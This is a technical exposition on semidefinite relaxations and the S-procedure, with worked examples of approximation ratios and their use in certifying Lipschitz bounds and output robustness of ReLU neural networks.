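With one indefinite and m definite constraints, the S-procedure may fail to prove a true inequality xᵀAx ≤ t. But it succeeds if the inequality still holds when the definite limits rise from 1 to α and the indefinite limit stays at 1. The rounded vector, before shrinking, lies in this larger set and has objective value SDP. Therefore SDP ≤ t, and multipliers prove the inequality for the original limits.

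Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the exact S-lemma follows from the approximate one. Let P and Q be symmetric matrices such that xᵀPx ≥ 0 implies xᵀQx > 0 for every nonzero x, and suppose xᵀPx is positive somewhere. Consider the problem

maximize −xᵀQx subject to −xᵀPx ≤ 1 and ε‖x‖² ≤ 1.

This problem has one definite constraint and at most one indefinite constraint. Its maximum stays bounded as ε goes to zero, because otherwise the solutions would grow without bound and their directions would approach a unit vector x with xᵀPx ≥ 0 and xᵀQx ≤ 0. The approximate lemma then gives bounded multipliers λ₀ and λ₁ for which Q − λ₀P + λ₁εI is positive semidefinite. Letting ε go to zero removes the term λ₁εI, so Q − λP is positive semidefinite for some λ ≥ 0. The factor α doesn't appear in this conclusion because it affects only how large the multipliers may be.

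They were interested in robust optimization, which looks for decisions that remain acceptable when the data are slightly wrong. A typical task is to check that yᵀAy + 2bᵀy ≤ t for every data error y in an intersection of ellipsoids centred at the origin. The linear term can be removed because the set contains −y whenever it contains y. Introducing a variable s with s² ≤ 1 and replacing 2bᵀy with 2s·bᵀy therefore leaves the maximum unchanged. The constraint s² ≤ 1 is definite, but it takes the place reserved for the indefinite one, so that rounding keeps s between −1 and 1 and only y has to shrink. The ratio bound therefore extends to objectives with linear terms if the constraints are homogeneous.

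For this constraint, p is the probability that a sum Σaᵢζᵢ with Σaᵢ² = 1 lies between −1 and 1. Ben-Tal and colleagues proved that p is at least ⅓ and conjectured that it is at least ½. *Proof of Tomaszewski's Conjecture on Randomly Signed Sums* (2020) proved the conjecture. The bound can't be raised further, because (ζ₁ + ζ₂)/√2 lies between −1 and 1 with probability exactly ½. With p = ½ and 10,000 rank-one constraints, α is 21.2. A decision that the S-procedure rejects in this setting fails for some error at most √α ≈ 4.6 times as large as those it was meant to withstand. When each constraint limits a single coordinate of y, a different argument lowers the factor from 4.6 to π/2.

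*Robust affine control of linear stochastic systems* (2018) quotes a later ratio of 2 ln(m + 1) + 2√(ln(m + 1)) + 1 for objectives with a linear term and m definite constraints. This ratio does not depend on the ranks. For m = 10,000 it is 25.5, which is smaller than the earlier ratio when the average rank is 9 or more.

### Examples with no bound

With two indefinite constraints, each may hold for a fair share of the sign choices, and yet no choice may satisfy both. He and colleagues give an example in two variables, with a parameter M > 0:

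maximize x₁² + x₂²/M

subject to Mx₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1, −Mx₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1 and M(x₁² − x₂²) ≤ 1.

All three constraint matrices are indefinite. The first two constraints together say that x₂² + M|x₁x₂| ≤ 1, so |x₂| ≤ 1 and x₁²x₂² ≤ 1/M². Write x₁² = c/M. The third constraint gives x₂² ≥ (c − 1)/M. If c is more than 1, multiplying this by x₁² gives x₁²x₂² ≥ c(c − 1)/M². It follows that c(c − 1) ≤ 1, so c is at most (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The other term of the objective, x₂²/M, is at most 1/M. Altogether,

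OPT ≤ 2.618/M.

In the relaxation, the identity matrix is feasible. Its off-diagonal entry is zero, so the terms with Mx₁x₂ vanish, and the left sides of the three constraints are 1, 1 and 0. Its objective value is 1 + 1/M, so SDP > 1 and

SDP/OPT > M/2.618 ≈ 0.38M.

The optimal X has 1 + 1/M and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so SDP = 1 + 2/M. For M = 1,000, the actual ratio of the SDP value to the true optimum is about 619. Since M can be arbitrarily large, no finite bound on this ratio holds for all problems with two variables and three constraints.

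Rounding this X gives one of the four vectors (±√(1 + 1/M), ±1). The first constraint holds for the two vectors whose coordinates have opposite signs, and the second for the two whose coordinates have the same sign. Each constraint therefore holds with probability ½, far above 1/87, but the two never hold together. The left side of the constraint that fails is always more than M.

Three is the smallest number of constraints for which this can happen with a well-behaved relaxation. If there are only two and the relaxation and its dual both attain their optimal values, some optimal X has rank one and SDP = OPT, even if both matrices are indefinite. Without that condition two constraints are enough, as another example of He and colleagues shows:

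maximize x₁² + x₁x₂ subject to x₁x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁² − x₂² ≤ 1.

If x₁x₂ is positive, then x₂² ≤ 1/x₁², so x₁² ≤ 1 + 1/x₁². This again gives x₁² ≤ 1.618, and the objective is at most 2.618. If x₁x₂ is zero or negative, the objective is at most 1. The point with x₁² = 1.618 and x₂ = 1/x₁ attains 2.618, so OPT = 2.618. In the relaxation, every positive multiple of the identity satisfies both constraints, because it makes their left sides zero, and the objective grows without limit as the multiple increases. The S-procedure cannot prove any upper bound, because a proof would require λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ − A to be positive semidefinite, where A is the matrix of the objective, and this matrix has trace −1 for all λ₁ and λ₂.

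Confining x to a ball with the constraint x₁² + x₂² ≤ R² makes SDP finite, and for R² ≥ √5 it leaves OPT at 2.618. But the matrix (R²/2)I is still feasible for the relaxation, so SDP is at least R²/2 and the ratio is at least 0.19R², or 19 at R = 10. Two indefinite constraints and one definite constraint are therefore enough to rule out any finite bound on the ratio, even though the feasible set is bounded.

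When the constraints set lower limits, the ratio of the true minimum to the relaxed minimum similarly stays at order m² for real variables if one constraint is indefinite. With several indefinite constraints the ratio has no bound, as shown by a problem from He and colleagues whose true minimum is 3 and whose relaxed minimum is 0.

### A bound computed from the relaxation's solution

The examples exclude a ratio that depends only on the number of constraints. They leave room for one that also depends on the matrices, and He and colleagues derive such a bound for maximization with any mixture of definite and indefinite constraints. Let X be an optimal solution of the relaxation, and let ‖AₖX‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of AₖX. If there are d definite and k indefinite constraints, then SDP/OPT is at most

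1 + max{20 + 8 ln d, min{(20 + 8 ln k)·N, √(200·Q)}},

where N is the largest ‖AₖX‖ among the indefinite constraints and Q is the sum of their squares. If one of the two kinds of constraint is absent, its term drops out.

The proof draws a Gaussian vector ξ with covariance X. The fourth-moment argument above shows that the objective at ξ reaches its average, SDP, with probability more than 0.03. Each form ξᵀAₖξ has an average of at most 1 and a variance of at most 2‖AₖX‖². An exponential tail estimate gives the terms with logarithms, and Chebyshev's inequality gives the square root. The variance is always small for a definite constraint, because the eigenvalues that determine it are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. For an indefinite constraint, large eigenvalues of opposite sign can cancel in the average but not in the variance.

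With 1,000 definite constraints, 20 + 8 ln d is about 75. That is the least the formula can give, however harmless the indefinite constraints are, and it is much weaker than the 29 that Nemirovski and colleagues guarantee when all 1,000 are definite. (The tail estimate printed in the 2007 preprint would actually require about 37 in place of 20. A sharper Gaussian estimate, similar to the one for ellitopes, restores the 20.)

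In the example with the parameter M, the three norms are about 0.71M, 0.71M and 1.41M for large M. The square-root term is the smaller of the two, and the bound is about 24.5M. The true ratio is about 0.62M, so the bound grows linearly with M, as the true ratio does, but is about 40 times too large.

The formula also requires a positive right-hand side. An inequality xᵀAx ≤ 0, such as the slope inequality of a neuron, is equivalent to requiring c·xᵀAx ≤ 1 for every c > 0, and the norm of cAX grows without bound as c increases unless AX = 0. The ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 is equivalent to two such inequalities with opposite signs.

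### Families that keep a small ratio

The worst-case ratio for a class of problems can be infinite even when the ratio for a particular problem in the class is small. With M = 1, the example has OPT = 5/3 and SDP = 3, a ratio of 1.8, though its three constraints are still indefinite. The large gap comes from the size of the coefficients and the way the first two constraints oppose each other. Whole families of problems with many indefinite constraints have no such gap.

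If the objective and all constraints are weighted sums of squares, the relaxation is exact for any number of constraints and any signs of the weights. As Pólik and Terlaky point out, substituting zᵢ = xᵢ² turns such a problem into a linear program. They also prove that the relaxation is exact when the objective and all constraints are combinations of two fixed forms xᵀPx and xᵀQx. This second result follows from a theorem by Dines that the pairs (xᵀPx, xᵀQx) form a convex set, so for each average of such pairs that the relaxation can produce, some single vector attains it. Both examples of He and colleagues involve three independent forms, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂.

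Nesterov's bound of π/2 for positive semidefinite objectives still applies when the constraints are weighted sums of squares, even if the objective is not, as long as the constraints keep the variables bounded. There can be thousands of inequalities like 5x₁² − 3x₂² ≤ 1, because his rounding sets every xᵢ² equal to Xᵢᵢ, whatever the signs of the weights. Lipschitz certificates for networks with one hidden layer also stay within a constant factor of the true optimum, although every neuron adds an indefinite slope inequality.

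## Lipschitz certificates for one hidden layer: a constant ratio for any number of neurons

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's output can change, whatever the input. Once the bound is computed, certifying an input takes a single run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute even with one hidden layer. For such networks, however, with any number of neurons, a semidefinite relaxation gives at most 1.253 or 1.783 times a closely related quantity, depending on how one measures changes to the input.

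### From on/off patterns to signs

A ReLU network with n hidden neurons and one output computes

f(x) = c₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙ·max(0, wₙ·x + bₙ).

At almost every input, each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. If yᵢ records the state of neuron i, the gradient of f is Σ yᵢcᵢwᵢ. This equals Ay, where A is the matrix with columns cᵢwᵢ. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm at any input, but working out which patterns y actually occur is hard. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, therefore study the formal global Lipschitz constant,

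FGL = max ‖Ay‖ over all y in {0, 1}ⁿ,

which allows every pattern and so is never smaller than the true constant. Letting each yᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 would not change the maximum, because a norm is a convex function of y and is largest at a corner of the cube. The FGL therefore also covers smooth activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, such as the sigmoid.

The right norm for measuring the gradient depends on how the attacker may change the input. If the attacker may move the input by a distance of at most ε (an ℓ2 perturbation), the output changes by at most ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ perturbation), the bound becomes ε times ‖Ay‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

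To apply the theorems about signs, we write yᵢ = ½(tᵢ + t₀), where t₀, t₁, …, tₙ are signs. The extra variable t₀ removes the linear terms. It does not change the possible values of ‖Ay‖, because t₀ = 1 gives every pattern of zeros and ones, t₀ = −1 gives the negatives of those patterns, and ‖−Ay‖ = ‖Ay‖.

For ℓ2 perturbations the square of the FGL is now the maximum of

¼‖Σ cᵢwᵢ(tᵢ + t₀)‖²

over n + 1 signs. A squared length is never negative, so this is a positive semidefinite form, and Nesterov's theorem gives SDP ≤ (π/2)·OPT. Taking square roots, the relaxation's bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 times the FGL.

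For ℓ∞ perturbations, ‖Ay‖₁ is the largest value of s·Ay over vectors s of signs, one for each input coordinate. The FGL is then the maximum of

½ Σ cᵢ(s·wᵢ)(tᵢ + t₀).

Every term multiplies one of the signs in s by one of the signs tᵢ, so the objective is bilinear. The ratio is at most Grothendieck's constant, for which Wang and colleagues use the upper bound 1.783. (The bounds from October 2026 lower this only to 1.780.)

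Both arguments work for any activation function whose slope lies between two numbers a and b. Replacing yᵢ with ½(b − a)tᵢ + ½(a + b)t₀ preserves the form of the objective.

Measuring the perturbation differently can make the problem easier or much harder. If the attacker has a budget for the sum of all coordinate changes (ℓ1), the FGL is the largest absolute entry of Ay over all choices of y. One can find it by checking two cases for each row of A, switching on only the neurons with positive entries or only those with negative ones. For ℓp perturbations with p strictly between 1 and 2, Wang and colleagues point out that known hardness results rule out an efficient method with any constant ratio.

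### The 2018 certificate

The ℓ∞ relaxation is older than its guarantee. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, took f to be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. Integrating the gradient along the line from x to a perturbed input x′ gives

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε·max ‖∇f‖₁,

where the maximum runs over the box around x. They replaced this maximum by the FGL and the FGL by its semidefinite relaxation. The relaxation depends only on the weights, so one solution serves all inputs. They compared their problem with Max-Cut but gave no bound on the relaxation's error. Wang and colleagues showed that the program has the same value as their own, so it is within a factor of 1.783 of the FGL.

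Raghunathan and colleagues also used the bound to train networks. In its dual form it reads

¼·[D·λ(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cⱼ, 0)],

where M is the symmetric matrix of the objective, D is its number of rows, and λ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. Any vector c gives a valid bound, so they adjusted c together with the network's weights by gradient descent and never had to solve the program fully during training. Their network for MNIST digits misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images. The certificate proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could not raise the error above 35%.

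The constant ratio matters for this kind of training because the bound is at most 1.783 times the FGL, so a penalty on the bound never penalizes a network with a small FGL as if it were very sensitive.

### LipSDP and the slope constraints

Fazlyab and colleagues built LipSDP on the slope inequalities from the first section instead of on patterns. For two inputs that differ by Δx, with Δzᵢ the change in the output of neuron i, these are

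Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − wᵢ·Δx) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, n,

and LipSDP bounds (Σ cᵢΔzᵢ)² subject to these inequalities and ‖Δx‖² ≤ 1. All n slope constraints are indefinite. The examples in the previous section show that even two indefinite constraints and a ball can make the ratio SDP/OPT as large as one likes, so nothing said there promises a useful bound.

But each slope constraint means that Δzᵢ = yᵢ(wᵢ·Δx) for some yᵢ between 0 and 1. The change in the output is then Σ yᵢcᵢ(wᵢ·Δx) = Ay·Δx, which is at most ‖Ay‖, with equality when Δx points along Ay. So the optimum of the slope problem is the square of the FGL, the same as in the sign problem.

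A short calculation shows that LipSDP, in the version with one multiplier per neuron, always gives the same value as the sign relaxation. This does not follow from the slope and sign problems having the same optimum, because problems with equal optima can have different relaxations. Wang and colleagues identify this version of LipSDP as the dual of the slope problem's relaxation, and in their experiments its values matched those of the sign relaxation to every printed digit.

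Relaxing the slope problem replaces each number Δzᵢ by a vector Zᵢ, and Δx by a matrix P whose squared entries add up to at most 1. With pᵢ = Pᵀwᵢ, the slope constraint becomes ‖Zᵢ‖² ≤ Zᵢ·pᵢ, which confines Zᵢ to the ball with centre ½pᵢ and radius ½‖pᵢ‖. The square root of the objective is the length of Σ cᵢZᵢ, or equivalently the largest value of q·Σ cᵢZᵢ over unit vectors q. For fixed P and q, the best choice of Zᵢ in each ball gives

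½ Σ (cᵢ(pᵢ·q) + |cᵢ|‖pᵢ‖).

Relaxing the sign problem replaces t₀, …, tₙ by unit vectors v₀, …, vₙ. The square root of the relaxed objective is the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) of the matrix ½Σ cᵢwᵢ(vᵢ + v₀)ᵀ. This norm is the largest value of ½Σ cᵢpᵢ·(vᵢ + v₀) over the same matrices P. The best vᵢ points along pᵢ if cᵢ is positive and against it if cᵢ is negative, which gives the expression above with v₀ in place of q. The two relaxations therefore have the same value for every network. LipSDP attains this value too, because large multipliers strictly satisfy its matrix inequality, which guarantees strong duality.

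LipSDP therefore also has a ratio of √(π/2), even though it has n indefinite constraints. The rounding first turns the unit vectors into signs, which give a pattern y. Only then does it choose Δx along Ay and set Δzᵢ = yᵢ(wᵢ·Δx), so every slope constraint holds without any repair.

One multiplier per neuron is necessary for this result. Fazlyab and colleagues also offer a faster version, LipSDP-Layer, with a single multiplier for the whole layer. This amounts to adding up the slope constraints, which leaves only ‖Δz‖² ≤ Δz·WΔx, where W is the matrix with rows wᵢ. For a given Δx, the largest possible output change is then ½(c·WΔx + ‖c‖‖WΔx‖). Choosing Δx to make ‖WΔx‖ as large as possible, with the sign that makes the first term nonnegative, shows that the bound is at least half of ‖c‖‖W‖, the product of the two layers' norms. That product can be far too large. For example,

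f(x) = 100·max(0, x₁/100) + (1/100)·max(0, 100x₂)

is just max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), so its Lipschitz constant is √2. The norm product is about 10,000, so LipSDP-Layer returns at least 5,000, while the version with separate multipliers returns exactly √2.

### Three neurons

Take three neurons with two inputs, no biases and output weights 1, whose weight vectors w₁, w₂, w₃ have length 1 and lie 120° apart. The gradient has length 1 when one neuron is on, and also when two are on, because two unit vectors at 120° add up to a unit vector. When all three are on, the vectors cancel and the gradient is 0. The FGL is therefore 1, and so is the true Lipschitz constant, since moving from 0 to w₁ raises the output from 0 to 1.

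Because w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, the variable t₀ drops out of the sign problem, and the objective becomes

¼‖t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + t₃w₃‖² = ¼(3 − t₁t₂ − t₁t₃ − t₂t₃).

This is half the number of edges cut in the triangle from the first section. The triangle's maximum cut of 2 and relaxation value of 2.25 become 1 and 9/8, so the relaxation bounds the Lipschitz constant by √(9/8) ≈ 1.061.

LipSDP proves the same bound with equal multipliers. Writing S = Δz₁w₁ + Δz₂w₂ + Δz₃w₃, we have

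(9/8)‖Δx‖² − (Δz₁ + Δz₂ + Δz₃)² = 2‖S − ¾Δx‖² + 3 Σ Δzᵢ(wᵢ·Δx − Δzᵢ).

The first term on the right is a square, and the slope inequalities make the second nonnegative, so the output changes by at most 1.061·‖Δx‖. The norm product gives a bound of 2.12·‖Δx‖, twice as large.

In larger networks of the same kind, the ratio can approach its upper limit of √(π/2). These networks have many random unit weight vectors in d dimensions, together with their opposites, and the output weights are again 1. The weight vectors cancel as before, and the sign problem is the one with random points on a sphere that was used to show that π/2 is the best constant. The relaxation's Lipschitz bound is too large by a factor of about 1.11 in two dimensions and 1.15 in three, and this factor approaches the limit as d grows.

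### From ratio to certified radius

Suppose the right class leads some other class by a margin of g at the input x, and L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between their scores. No perturbation smaller than g/L can reverse the order of the two classes, so g/L is the certified radius for this pair. The certified radius for the classification is the smallest of these over all wrong classes. If L is at most α times the FGL, the radius is at least 1/α times what the exact FGL would certify. That fraction is at least 56% for ℓ∞ perturbations and 80% for ℓ2, and it is 94% in the three-neuron network.

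The guarantee applies to the radius but not to the bound on the worst score, f(x) + εL. When the network classifies x correctly, the two terms have opposite signs, so their sum can be close to zero. A small relative error in L can then change the sum by a large factor.

Ten classes form 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own constant. Fazlyab and colleagues instead compute one constant L for the whole vector of scores and certify the radius g/(√2·L). The √2 is needed because two scores can move in opposite directions, which changes their difference by up to √2 times the length of the change in the score vector.

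### Measurements on trained networks

Wang and colleagues implemented their relaxations in a tool called GeoLIP and tested it on MNIST networks with 8 to 256 hidden neurons, all with test accuracy above 92%. For comparison, they computed gradients at 200,000 random inputs. The largest sampled gradient is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant and therefore on the FGL.

| Hidden neurons | ℓ∞ bound | Largest sampled gradient, ℓ∞ | Quotient | ℓ2 bound | Largest sampled gradient, ℓ2 | Quotient |
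|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142.19 | 134.76 | 1.06 | 6.531 | 6.527 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 185.18 | 175.24 | 1.06 | 8.801 | 8.795 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 287.60 | 253.89 | 1.13 | 12.573 | 11.901 | 1.06 |
| 128 | 346.27 | 266.22 | 1.30 | 15.205 | 13.030 | 1.17 |
| 256 | 425.04 | 306.98 | 1.38 | 18.590 | 14.610 | 1.27 |

With 8 and 16 neurons, they could also compute the exact FGL by trying every on/off pattern. It matched the largest sampled ℓ∞ gradient in both cases and exceeded the largest sampled ℓ2 gradient by at most 0.004. For these networks, the relaxation is therefore about 6% too high for ℓ∞ and less than 0.1% too high for ℓ2.

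The quotients grow with the number of neurons, but the relaxation is not necessarily getting worse. Random inputs may miss the steepest regions of a larger network, and the FGL may exceed the true constant. At least one of these happens for ℓ2 and 256 neurons. The quotient of 1.27 is above √(π/2), so by the theorem the FGL is at least 18.590/1.2533 ≈ 14.83, which is more than the largest sampled gradient.

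Older methods did much worse, especially for ℓ∞. At 256 neurons, the norm product was 2,697 for ℓ∞ and 35.7 for ℓ2. LiPopt, a tool by Latorre and colleagues that treats the gradient norm as a general polynomial, gave 1,012 for ℓ∞. Scaman and Virmaux trace part of the norm product's error to the assumption that the first layer's strongest output direction lines up with the direction to which the second layer responds most. If W is nearly rank one and these two directions are random, the product exceeds the FGL by a factor of about π.

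Two programs with the same value can take very different times to solve. For ℓ2 and 256 neurons, the sign relaxation took 4 seconds and LipSDP took 758 seconds. The sign relaxation's matrix has 257 rows, while LipSDP's has 1,040 because it also has a row for each of the 784 pixels. Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP on networks with a single hidden layer of up to 3,000 neurons, which took about 12 minutes.

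### Where the FGL exceeds the true constant

The ratios compare the relaxation with the FGL, which can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by an arbitrarily large factor. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) computes x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its FGL is 2 because the FGL allows both neurons to be on together, which no input can cause. The network max(0, x) − 0.99·max(0, x) has a Lipschitz constant of 0.01, but its FGL is 1 because the FGL includes the pattern with only the first neuron on. Replacing 0.99 with values closer to 1 makes the factor as large as desired. Both networks have a negative output weight.

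*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that the FGL is the true ℓ2 constant if all output weights are positive and there are no biases. One way to see this is to feed the network the longest gradient z = Ay as its input. Switching any one neuron in the pattern y cannot make z longer, so cᵢwᵢ·z > 0 for every neuron that is on in y and cᵢwᵢ·z < 0 for every neuron that is off. When every cᵢ is positive, the input z therefore turns on exactly the neurons that are on in y, so the pattern occurs. Biases do not change the result if the input may be arbitrarily large, because multiplying z by a big enough number makes them negligible. If cᵢ is negative, the input z puts neuron i in the opposite state from its state in y.

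A global constant is also the same for every input. Near a particular image, many neurons stay on or stay off, so a certificate for that image only needs to cover the patterns that can occur nearby. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, tested a CIFAR-10 image classifier with about 65,000 neurons and several layers. Under ℓ2 perturbations, they certified 47.5% accuracy with the norm product alone and 63.5% with their own method, which bounds the output around each image separately. For one hidden layer, the constants 1.253 and 1.783 also hold for a local version of the FGL in which some neurons are known to be on or off, because fixing yᵢ at 0 removes a term, fixing it at 1 replaces tᵢ by t₀, and the objective remains of the same type.

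### More hidden layers

With two hidden layers, each entry of the gradient is a sum of products yⱼzₖ, where yⱼ is the state of a first-layer neuron and zₖ is the state of a second-layer neuron. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the signs s of the input coordinates add a third factor, so the objective becomes cubic. Each further layer raises the degree by one. The matrix X of a semidefinite relaxation contains averages of products of two variables, so the rounding arguments for quadratic forms no longer apply. It is an open question whether an efficient method can approximate general cubic problems of this kind within a constant factor. The coefficients here have a special form because they come from products of weight matrices, but Wang and colleagues found no way to use this in a proof.

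The slope constraints extend to deeper networks because the same inequality can be written for every neuron in every layer. LipSDP and GeoLIP therefore still give valid bounds, but nobody has proved a constant ratio in this case. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls LipSDP's bounds the least conservative of any polynomial-time method, but adds that LipSDP scales badly to deep and wide networks. EP-LipSDP addresses this by turning the program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026).

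Wang and colleagues also tested GeoLIP for ℓ∞ on MNIST networks with two, six and seven hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The bounds were 529, 5,157 and 8,327, and the largest sampled gradients were 312, 1,169 and 1,131. The ratio of the bound to the largest sampled gradient therefore rises from 1.7 with two hidden layers to 7.4 with seven, compared with 1.13 for one hidden layer of the same width. GeoLIP's bound for the deepest network was still about 10,000 times smaller than the norm product, which was 82 million. It is unclear from these measurements how much of the remaining gap comes from the relaxation, from the FGL or from the sampling. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an approximation of the true Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor for networks with two or more hidden layers, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope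 Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

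## Output certificates for ReLU networks: which assumptions fail

A Lipschitz certificate limits how fast a network's output can change, while an output certificate directly proves that the output f(x) cannot rise above zero anywhere in a given set of inputs. For a classifier, f is again the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. The theorem of Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky, which would keep SDP/OPT below about 20 for 10,000 rank-one constraints, does not apply to the ReLU problem. It assumes that every constraint puts an upper limit of 1 on a positive semidefinite form and that the objective has no linear terms, and the ReLU problem violates all of these assumptions. A network with three neurons shows that no other theorem can guarantee a finite ratio either.

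### The ReLU equation is indefinite

For a neuron with weighted sum y and output z, the left side of the ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 is the quadratic form z² − yz. In the coordinates (y, z), its matrix has 0 and 1 on the diagonal and −½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues solve λ² − λ − ¼ = 0, so they are

(1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21 and (1 − √2)/2 ≈ −0.21.

The form is therefore indefinite. It equals 1 at (y, z) = (0, 1) and −1 at (2, 1).

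Rescaling the weights does not make the quadratic form positive semidefinite. If y = w·x with no bias, the form in x and z has eigenvalues ½(1 ± √(1 + ‖w‖²)), and one of them is negative for every nonzero w. Adding the equations of several neurons does not help either, because the sum still contains products of z with x but no x² terms to balance them.

Some neurons can be eliminated before the relaxation. If y is positive for every allowed input, then z = y, and if y is always negative, then z = 0. Each remaining neuron, where y can take either sign, contributes an indefinite constraint. The logarithmic bound allows one such constraint, but examples by He and colleagues show that two of them and a ball constraint can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

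This removes the theorem's guarantee but does not prove that the gap is large for networks. The Lipschitz problem also had an indefinite constraint for every neuron and still kept a constant ratio, because its rounding could produce any on/off pattern. In the output problem, the rounding can't do this because the input x determines the pattern.

### Shrinking does not repair an equation

The proof of the logarithmic bound divides its random vector by √α to make it feasible. This does not work for a ReLU with input y and output z, which must satisfy z(z − y) = 0. If the draw gives y = 1 and z = 0.8, then z(z − y) = −0.16. Dividing both numbers by √19.8 ≈ 4.45 changes this to −0.008, and no further division makes it zero. The pairs (y, z) that a ReLU can produce lie on two rays from the origin, one with z = 0 and y ≤ 0, the other with z = y ≥ 0. Shrinking a pair moves it straight toward the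 origin, so a pair that starts off these two rays stays off them.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, writes the condition as an inequality, z(z − y) ≤ 0, which is equivalent to the equation when z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y. The inequality gives the relaxation a larger feasible set, which may help solvers. When Ueda and colleagues removed the constraints one kind at a time, they found that the ReLU equations and the upper limits on the activations mattered most for strict feasibility. The inequality does not make rounding easier to repair, however, because if a rounded point violates it, z(z − y) is positive and stays positive after division by α.

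We can always get a feasible point by keeping the rounded input, moving it into the allowed set if necessary, and running the network on it. To bound the gap this way, we would also have to show that the network's output at this point is at least some fixed fraction of SDP. This is false in general for ReLU networks, as the three-neuron example below shows.

### Biases and off-centre inputs

The theorem also excludes linear terms. A bias b adds the term −bz to the neuron's equation, an input box that is not centred at zero adds a term in x, and the objective is itself linear in z. As in the Lipschitz problem, an extra variable t with t² = 1 can turn every linear term into a product of two variables:

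z(z − w·x − bt) = 0, (x − lt)(x − ut) ≤ 0, and the objective t(c·z).

This homogenized problem has the same OPT as the original because solutions with t = −1 are just the negatives of those with t = 1, and it has the same SDP because the matrix X already had a row for the constant 1.

The new problem still does not fit the theorem, because t² = 1 is another equation that shrinking breaks. If a rounded vector satisfied every neuron's equation, dividing it by 4.45 would give a vector that describes a different network, with biases and inputs 4.45 times smaller. A pixel confined to values between 0.6 and 0.8 would end up between 0.13 and 0.18.

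The homogenized box constraint is also indefinite, since its 2×2 matrix has determinant −(u − l)²/4. Measuring the input from the centre of the box avoids this, because the constraint becomes d² ≤ r² for the deviation d. But the centre then adds a bias to each neuron's weighted sum, so the linear term moves from the input to the neurons and isn't eliminated.

Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos have a method for handling linear terms that appear only in the objective, but it requires a feasible set that contains −v whenever it contains v. A ReLU's input-output pairs don't meet this condition, since they include (1, 1) but not (−1, −1). Other bounds allow ellipsoid constraints with different centres. *An Improved Analysis of Semidefinite Approximation Bound for Nonconvex Nonhomogeneous Quadratic Optimization* (2014) strengthens one of these bounds and applies it to quadratic problems over assignment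 polytopes. They don't cover the ReLU equation, because it is not convex and ellipsoid constraints are.

### A ratio depends on where zero is

Even a small ratio would not ensure that a certificate succeeds. Suppose a network's largest output is 10, the relaxation gives 12, and the user wants to prove that the output stays below 11. The network is safe and the ratio is only 1.2, but the certificate fails because the relaxation's bound is above 11.

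We subtract the threshold from the output and compare the result with zero. In the S-procedure of Fazlyab and colleagues, for instance, the threshold d appears only in the corner entry −2d of one matrix. Changing d shifts OPT and SDP by the same amount, so their difference stays at 2, but their ratio can take almost any value.

| Threshold d | OPT − d | SDP − d | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
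| 5 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| 11 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Shifting the output bias shows that a relaxation that is not exact cannot have a finite ratio. Suppose SDP ≤ α·OPT held with a finite α for every ReLU network whose maximum is not negative. Take any network, with maximum M, and lower its output bias by M. The new network has a maximum of 0, so its relaxation has a value of at most α·0 = 0. The original relaxation's value is higher by M, so it is at most M. Since the relaxation is an upper bound, it must be exact. A finite ratio would therefore let the relaxation decide every safety question correctly, which would be surprising for a polynomial-time method because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard.

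A small network proves directly that it does not happen. For inputs between −1 and 1, let

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1.

The first two terms add up to x, and the last two to −x, so f is zero on the whole interval. The relaxation's maximum is ½, reached when x is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the first and third neurons output their correct values, which average ½ and 1. The second neuron always outputs 0, although it should output 1 when x = −1. Its equation still holds because 0 is one of the two values the equation allows. The inequality z ≥ −x would rule out 0 at x = −1, but the relaxation enforces it only on average, and the average of −x is 0. The objective is then ½ − 0 − 1 + 1 = ½.

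The usual relaxation confines every activation to its correct range, which does not exclude this solution. Adding pairwise products of the linear inequalities as constraints does exclude it, because the product (z + x)(1 − x) should never be negative but averages −1 for the second neuron. Without these constraints, multiplying the three output weights and the output bias by 100 raises the relaxation's maximum to 50, while f remains zero.

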